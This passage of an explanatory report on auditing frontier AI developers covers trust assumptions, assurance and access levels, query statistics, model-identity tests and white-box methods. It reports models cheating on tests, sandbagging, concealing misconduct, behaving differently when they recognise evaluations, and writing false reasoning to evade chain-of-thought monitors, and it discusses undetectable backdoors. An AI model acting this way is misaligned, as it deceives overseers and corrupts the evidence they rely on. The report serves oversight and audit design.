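An auditor can follow the same rule by writing each finding in the form "conclusion C follows from evidence E if assumptions A1 to Ak hold." E is what the auditor observed directly, such as test results or documents. The k assumptions are whatever else must be true for C to follow. If one turns out to be false, E no longer supports C, although C may still be true.

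Writing a finding this way also exposes gaps in the reasoning, such as the one METR found in Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and development. An author who finds a gap has to gather more evidence, weaken the conclusion or add the missing assumption to the list, where readers can decide whether to believe it. For the staff survey that Anthropic cited, the missing assumption might be "employees can estimate how much the model speeds up their work".

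The assumptions also need dates. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state each finding's assumptions and validity conditions, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

### Seven common assumptions

**The tested model is the one in use.** Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal research models and versions tuned for particular customers. Even versions with identical weights can behave differently if their standing instructions, filters or tools differ. An auditor can give the tested model and the model in use the same inputs and compare the statistical patterns in their outputs, which Brundage and colleagues call model signatures. A match does not show that both models have the same permissions, and it may no longer hold after the next update.

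**The records are complete.** An auditor can seldom detect a missing log by reading the other logs. Compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power, offers a separate check, since a large amount with no recorded purpose may point to an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically hard and expect auditors to take many compute figures on trust. Small runs could still go undetected, and a record that an agent ran does not show what it did.

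An audit may take it on trust that the developer's statements are true. To test this, an auditor can ask several employees the same question separately, compare their answers with internal documents and offer staff a protected way to report false statements. These checks work poorly against a mistake that everyone at the company shares. Repeating a developer's statement in a signed report does not verify it. Abadi and Needham similarly warn that a person who signs material that is already encrypted may not know what it contains.

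**The model behaves in tests as it does in use.** Evaluation awareness is the main threat to this assumption. Auditors can search the chain of thought for signs that the model recognized a test, and they can compare test results with incidents from everyday use. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and the comparison covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

**The auditor is competent.** A regulator could give the auditor a model with a deliberately planted flaw and see whether the auditor finds it. Success would show skill with that kind of flaw, while a new model might have a kind that nobody thought to plant. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Skilled people are scarce too. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it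 struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

**The auditor is independent.** Relying parties can ask who pays the auditor and whether its staff recently worked for the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but uses access and tokens (credit for running models) that companies provide. An auditor can also depend on a developer in ways that aren't financial. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic because it relies on the company's cooperation. Disclosure cannot show whether an auditor softened a finding in the hope of being invited back.

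**The published report is faithful.** Somebody who has seen the full text can compare it with the public one. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and promised to publish an updated review if the final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is material, because they cannot see the redacted passages.

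### How the doubts add up

An audit may rest on several assumptions that each look safe. If it needs five assumptions to be true, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25 percent, the sum of the five separate 5 percent chances. If the assumptions fail independently, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6 percent. To keep the upper limit at 5 percent, each of the five would have to be 99 percent likely.

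Backup evidence reduces the chance of error, but less so when the sources can fail together. Suppose two sources could each establish a point on its own, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both come from the same company, a single cause could corrupt them together, and the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 5 percent. If each source's 5 percent includes a 2 percent chance that one event spoils both, and their other errors are independent, both are wrong about 2.1 percent of the time, more than eight times as often as fully independent sources.

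Dependence between assumptions can therefore help or hurt an audit. An audit that needs all five assumptions to hold is less likely to fail if the assumptions tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 5 percent. But when an auditor uses two sources so that one can make up for the other, the second source adds little protection if both tend to fail together. An auditor who receives both a log and a staff member's account of the same event should ask whether the staff member relied on the log.

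Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, and "95 percent" is a judgement. The calculation is still useful for comparing assumptions and for showing that individually reasonable assumptions don't guarantee a safe conclusion.

### The example claim, written out

The claim "our internal agents cannot cause serious harm unnoticed" is too broad for any audit to establish. An auditor could support a narrower claim. The figures below are invented.

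*Conclusion:* From March to May, the company's monitors would have alerted staff within an hour to at least 85 percent of attempts by its internal agents to copy confidential data out of the company.

*Evidence:* In April, evaluators directed the agents to make 60 such attempts, and staff received an alert within an hour for 57 of them.

*Assumptions:*

1. The agents and monitors in the exercise had the same versions, settings and permissions as those in daily use from March to May.
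2. The company's list of internal agents was complete.
3. Managers told the truth when they said that nobody had warned the staff who handle alerts.
4. An agent acting without instructions would be no better at hiding an attempt than an agent following the evaluators' directions.
5. The evaluators were skilled enough to make their attempts as varied and as hard to detect as real ones.
6. The evaluators did not choose easy attempts, or leave out awkward results, to protect their access.
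7. The published report includes all 60 results, and the company's deletions do not change their meaning.

If the monitors caught only 85 percent of attempts, evaluators would see 57 or more catches out of 60 in about 1.5 percent of such exercises, provided that the attempts were independent and representative. The assumption about an agent acting without instructions is much harder to support than this statistical claim, because the evaluators cannot order an agent to act on its own initiative.

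Suppose a reader gives that assumption an 80 percent chance of holding and each of the other six 95 percent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 41 percent. Making one of the safer assumptions certain lowers this only to 38 percent, while raising the doubtful one to 95 percent lowers it to 30 percent. The auditor would therefore do better to spend the next week comparing the exercise with real incidents than confirming again that the versions matched.

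### What METR asked OpenAI to confirm

METR gave OpenAI a list of this kind when it evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to this new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which found many cases of cheating on the tests and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

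The public could not read the full checklist. Lucas Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, said METR had redacted additional details and specific language about it, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers knew that METR relied on assurances from OpenAI but could not judge their exact wording.

METR published more in November 2025, in its report on the later model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It assessed whether further development over the next six months could lead to either of two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or AI that can obtain resources and keep itself running without people. As with GPT-5, METR based its assessment partly on OpenAI's assertions, which it summarized beside the assumptions they supported.

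| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or otherwise mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than existing ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
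| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
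| METR's assumptions for its capability forecast were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR stated that it had not independently verified these assertions and assumed they were true. Its own evidence was mainly a measurement of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put this at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. An aggressive projection gave about 13 hours by April 2026, and METR believed that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to pose either danger. It therefore judged the risk low, unless a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power broke the trend.

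The table is useful because a reader can question each line. A company could truthfully say it has "no known evidence" without ever having looked for any, so that assurance is limited. OpenAI's assertion about monitoring, as METR summarized it, concerns GPT-5, so applying it to the newer model requires a further assumption. The published list also doesn't include an assurance that the model METR tested was the one OpenAI would release. Because all the assertions come from OpenAI, an error in its understanding of the model could affect several of them.

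### How two 2026 reports state their limits

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its main measurement, the model's time horizon, was not robust because the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks did not allow. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

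METR nevertheless judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the assumption that capabilities had stayed on their long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended less on METR's own measurement as a result. Readers could see this because METR set out all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

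METR also took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported cases in which the model cheated or concealed misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. This inference assumes that serious tendencies are about as visible as minor ones. METR recognized that if misconduct became rarer in later models, those models might only have learned to evade the monitors. It considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because it requires deep access to internal systems.

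METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. They informally understood that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

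METR's September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5 has a narrower scope. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days through an API, a connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs. It asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, or would do so once staff used the new model. METR wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess whether the model was misaligned. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

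Anthropic's own report on Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026), concluded that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic also said that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that findings from external testing were "consistent with this determination". That wording is compatible with METR's caveat, but a reader who saw only the executive summary could easily think that outsiders had verified the determination.

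METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. In their 5 November report, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

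These findings do not necessarily contradict the system card, because AI's share of a 1.9-fold acceleration could be less than a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, with other internal data and found that the public version understated the acceleration overall. An auditor with access only to the public version would have had to trust that it was accurate.

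### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor gets more time and access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents and that it has disclosed the relevant systems |
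| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
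| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between policies and documents. An AAL-2 audit can also catch carelessness and selective reporting of test results. Neither is designed to expose sophisticated fraud, so neither would be enough for a relying party who thinks the developer would cheat if it expected to get away with it. AAL-3 addresses most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded opponent that exploits every opportunity, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

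Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A relying party needs the list of assumptions even when the report states a level, because the list shows where the audit is weak, which a single number can hide. For example, an auditor might have excellent records but no way to confirm which model is in use, or might investigate thoroughly but be unable to publish the main evidence.

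In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice. METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 fit that level best, since both depended mainly on API access and some information from the developer. The November investigation at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 in its length, its use of internal data and its staff interviews. But it concentrated on how fast AI development was accelerating, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's safety and security practices and confirm that the models it examined were the ones in use.

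No known audit had reached AAL-3 or AAL-4 by December 2026. At the start of that year, Brundage and colleagues judged both levels infeasible but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn may obtain some of the access that AAL-3 requires, but they had been there for only weeks, and AAL-3 calls for an engagement of several years.

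## What an auditor can establish by querying a model

The simplest evidence an auditor can collect is a set of queries and the model's answers. A single harmful answer shows that the model can produce one. A record with no harmful answers is harder to interpret because, as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Once an auditor makes those assumptions explicit, they can calculate how much evidence such a record provides.

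### No failures in 3,000 queries

Suppose that a model fails on an unknown fraction p of queries. A failure is whatever the auditor is testing for, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. The chance that one query passes is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent queries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

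Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

An auditor who runs 3,000 queries and sees no failures can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The true rate may be zero, but the auditor cannot tell zero from 0.1 percent with this test. For a service that answers ten million queries a day, 0.1 percent means 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to ten failures a day, the auditor would need three million queries without a failure. Agents are harder to test this way because each run can take hours, and 60 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 5 percent.

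The limit also loosens when an auditor tests for many things at once. To be 95 percent confident that 20 limits all hold, the auditor can replace 0.05 in the equation with 0.05/20, which raises each limit to about 6/n. Cen and Alur (2024) warn in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that testing several criteria or repeating audits over time can invalidate simple statistical guarantees.

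They also show that the result depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. An auditor who presumes that a model is safe, and gives up that presumption only on strong evidence, will still call it safe after ten queries without a failure. An auditor who presumes that the model fails more than 0.1 percent of the time needs about 3,000 queries without a failure to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur note that presuming non-compliance gives companies a reason to disclose evidence, which they have little reason to do when presumed compliant. The rules for a New York City law on automated hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit, but do not specify which presumption applies.

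### Do the queries resemble real use?

The 3/n limit applies to real use only if the auditor's queries resemble those of real users and the same model answers both.

Even a representative sample can contain few of the queries that matter. If one real query in 1,000 concerns dangerous biology, 3,000 random queries will include about three on the subject. The auditor can instead make all 3,000 queries about dangerous biology. If the model fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for such queries is 0.1 percent, or about ten failures a day across the whole service. Calculating the daily figure requires knowing what share of real queries concern dangerous biology, which usually only the developer knows.

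The limit does not apply to people who search for failures on purpose. Someone with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) may be able to make the model fail every time, however rare such prompts are in ordinary traffic. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, and some of the most effective attacks are text that looks like nonsense to people.

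### Is the stated model answering?

Asking a model for its name does not establish its identity. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models usually claimed to be Meta's Llama when told so in their standing instructions. Even without such instructions, the models could rarely state their own size correctly.

A better method is to compare many answers statistically. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the interface under test and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two sets. If one model produced both sets, the result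 should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

The test detected alterations such as watermarking or lower numerical precision with a median probability of 77.4 percent, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed a model to save money or set it up incorrectly, so the differences do not prove deceit. Liang co-founded one of the nine providers, Together AI, and all of its interfaces passed. The team disclosed this connection in the paper and said it had shared no results with any provider before publication.

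Later methods need fewer queries. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requests only one answer per prompt from the interface. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model and ranks the interface's answer among them by how probable each is under the local copy. If the interface runs the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely.

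Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, consider a provider that secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so the auditor must distinguish a change of settings from a change of model. Their method calculates a score for each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the answer's token at position t under the claimed model, Hₜ is the average surprisal expected at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. A different setting tends to shift the scores of all answers together, so the auditor first adjusts for a common shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, which are improbable if the claimed model generated them, and compares the count with a threshold set from honest configurations.

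In tests with 200 requests, the method detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest providers in at most 6.9 percent of audits. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected the substitution when Mei and colleagues calibrated them for the same honest variation. The company TokenRhythm Technologies ran these tests on its own method, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

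The method has two weaknesses for an auditor of frontier models. It detected a substitute at most 7 percent of the time on long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. A developer's neighbouring versions are likely to be this similar. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which outside auditors of closed models rarely have. These auditors can still use the test by Gao and colleagues to compare answers from the interface they received for the audit with answers from the public one or from an earlier date. This can reveal a difference but cannot establish which version is the stated model. Cryptographic proof of which model answered would be more direct, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

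Some companies that resell access to other companies' models do substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but whose answers matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This is evidence about resellers' incentives to cut costs, but it does not show that any frontier developer has given auditors a different model from the one it sells.

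### Queries the developer can recognise

An identity test can fail if the provider knows which queries come from the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and answer other queries with a cheaper one. A developer who recognised a safety audit could similarly apply stricter filters to it. This is easy when the auditor uses a dedicated account, because the developer knows that every query on the account is a test.

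Auditors can respond by sending some unannounced queries through ordinary accounts, worded as ordinary requests. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. both designed their tests to work with natural prompts, which a provider cannot easily pick out. An auditor might run the main tests openly, repeat a random sample of them through ordinary accounts, and compare the answers. A developer who wanted to treat auditors differently would then have to recognise the hidden queries too.

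Unannounced queries reach only what the public can use, so they reveal nothing about unreleased models or internal agents. They also go through the public product's filters, and the responses usually omit the full chain of thought. A request for help with a weapon looks suspicious whoever sends it. Unannounced queries are therefore most useful for checking that the auditor's interface matches the public one, and much less useful for testing the most dangerous capabilities.

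### When the model recognises the test

A model can still recognise a test when the developer does not know that an auditor is running it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test or a live product. They then calculated the chance that the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

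The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company outscored that company's older ones, though all of them are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and others found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores do not show a trend.

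Some models consider whether they are being tested without being asked, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of remarks about being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

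Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose activations distinguished tests from real conversations. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested.

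Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research that links such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But in a 2026 study of open reasoning models, Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks had at most a small effect on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1 percent in how readily they complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they did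 not.

The studies covered different models and behaviours, so they may all be correct. An auditor cannot assume that a new model resembles the 20 with little or no gap, and must check that model. A test can also make a model's behaviour look either better or worse than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

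Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of an auditor's 3,000 queries as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 queries are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit that a clean record sets on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. At ten million queries a day, the model could then fail up to 100,000 times a day instead of 10,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit on its failure rate in real use.

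More realistic tests help keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. In a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, the auditor removes the last answer from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. The auditor usually has to get these conversations from the developer, and few ordinary conversations contain the rare situations that worry auditors most. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of the test.

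Evaluators may decide that their results are unusable. Heidari and colleagues report, citing Anthropic, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Is querying enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They point out that rare failures are hard to find and that an auditor who can only send queries cannot examine the parts of a system separately. A safe model and an unsafe model behind a good filter may give the same answers, but the difference matters if the company's own staff use the model without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a query does reveal a failure, the auditor learns little about its cause.

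Cen and Alur instead ask what kind of access an auditor cannot do without. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. Two models can have the same data, procedure or design and still behave very differently, so an auditor cannot establish how the released model behaves by inspecting any of these. Querying the trained model produces evidence about the system itself, much as a crash test does for a car. It also exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor use the same test on many systems and try situations that have not yet arisen.

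Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices during an audit, but a model that recognises a test may also behave better during it (evaluation awareness). The guarantee also fails if a model other than the deployed one answers the auditor. Cen and Alur list how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system as an open problem.

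The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum, but they say it is not enough in every context. It cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues on its limits. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful and recommend combining black-box and white-box attacks. Neither group would accept an audit based only on documents as evidence of how a model behaves.

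Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for greater scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, since an audit that must cover many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Much of this difference comes from their examples. Cen and Alur mainly discuss hiring software, where an auditor needs to know how often the software selects people from different groups and can estimate those rates well from queries. The case for deeper access is stronger for frontier models, because the failures that matter most in them may be rare, hidden or specific to situations that a test cannot reproduce.

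## What an auditor gains from a model's internals and from modifying it

An auditor can learn more about the failures that queries miss by observing more of what the model computes, or by modifying the model and testing the result. Both methods require extra access from the developer. Findings from a modified model also may not apply to the one people use.

### What each step of access adds

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but an ordinary interface returns only the token the model selects. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs fewer queries. Suppose that at one step in a task, an agent has a 0.04 percent chance of choosing the command that deletes its log. If the auditor sees only the agent's choices and repeats that step 3,000 times, there is a 30 percent chance of never seeing a deletion (0.9996³⁰⁰⁰). With access to the probabilities, a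 single query shows the 0.04 percent. To get the probability of a longer answer, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The result applies only to that exact wording after that exact prompt, so the auditor still has to think of the right situation to test.

The chain of thought can show why a model failed a task, such as whether it decided to refuse or tried and got lost. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside organizations could read the chain of thought directly, which helped them identify scheming and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). This method depends on the model writing down what it is doing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li and others in which frontier models wrote false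 reasoning and got past chain-of-thought monitors 16 to 36 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Model versions without refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only" models, answer even harmful requests. If the public model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, an auditor cannot tell whether it could. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biologists and other specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. The panel scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

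Activations let an auditor look for things the model never writes. The simplest tool is a probe, which calculates a score from the activations at one point in the model:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the auditor fits on labelled examples, such as statements the model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. A high score on a new answer suggests that the model is in a state similar to the one in the dishonest examples, though the probe may have picked up something else those examples share. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the auditor tries to work out what each one represents. Gradients show how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Auditors can use them to search for inputs that cause a failure, and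 *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists them among the ways to look for backdoors.

An auditor who has the weights can run all these methods as often as necessary, keep the tests secret from the developer and be sure that every test runs on the same version of the model. But even the full weights do not make an audit conclusive. Shafi Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, for some simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a fault that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

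Training checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. By comparing them, an auditor can find out when a behaviour appeared. If an early copy could write malicious software and the final one cannot, later training may have removed the ability or only suppressed it, so the auditor knows to examine it more closely. Auditors can also use checkpoints to test claims about training itself. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI will give some checkpoints to Apollo Research, which has to assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert oversight.

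### The access levels of January 2026

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into a scheme for testing dangerous capabilities. The scheme separates access to the model, information about the model and time, because an auditor may have plenty of one and little of another. More of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, output probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues think none can fully replace another. Even an auditor who has seen the whole training set may find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model, and an auditor with one week will not get through a large file of documents.

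They then propose three Access Levels (ALs), each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens, the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the auditor specifies, direct access to the filters |
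| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, standing instructions, tools and permissions, the developer's statements about its own tests, the design and performance of safeguards | Detailed methods of the developer's tests, operating settings and tool configurations | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
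| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

These levels describe the access an auditor received, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit justifies. An auditor with AL3 access who did poor work would still provide little assurance.

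Charnock and colleagues count checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought as black-box access, since the auditor still only sends inputs and reads outputs. A customer has none of these. Two reports that mention black-box access may describe very different examinations, so readers need to look for the list of what the auditor received.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on what companies had already provided and partly on the wording of a European code of practice. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, and they note that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more. The levels are therefore a better guide to what a developer can reasonably offer than to the access an auditor needs to support a given conclusion. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods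 on a closed model. That may be changing, since Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's November agreements allow researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

### Changing the model and reasoning back

When an auditor modifies a model, the results are direct evidence only about the modified model. Applying them to the deployed model requires a further assumption, which belongs on the audit's list of trust assumptions.

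| Change | What the auditor can find out | What must hold for the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | How well the model performs after a few worked examples | The training brought out an ability that was already there |
| Steering the activations | How the model behaves when an internal signal, such as recognition of a test, is weaker or stronger | The change affected that signal and little else |
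| Switching safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing refuses or filters | The auditor knows how often the safeguards fail, or the people in question use the model without them |
| Changing the test environment | Whether the behaviour depends on signs of a test | The two versions differ only in those signs, and real use resembles the more realistic one |

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and 55 after fine-tuning on one worked solution. It may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or the example may have taught it something simple, such as the right format for calling a tool. To help distinguish these, the auditor can give the same training to a model known to be doing its best and see how much it improves. An accusation of sandbagging requires assuming that the example didn't teach the model enough to explain the gain. But if the developer wants to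 know what a thief with the weights could achieve, 55 is a better estimate than 20 either way.

To steer a model, the auditor adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v is usually the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and α sets the strength of the steering. But v may also encode differences the auditor did not intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty in *AuditBench* and found that the models often admitted to faults they did not have. An auditor can check for such side effects by steering with a random vector of the same size, and by testing whether the steered model still performs normally on unrelated tasks.

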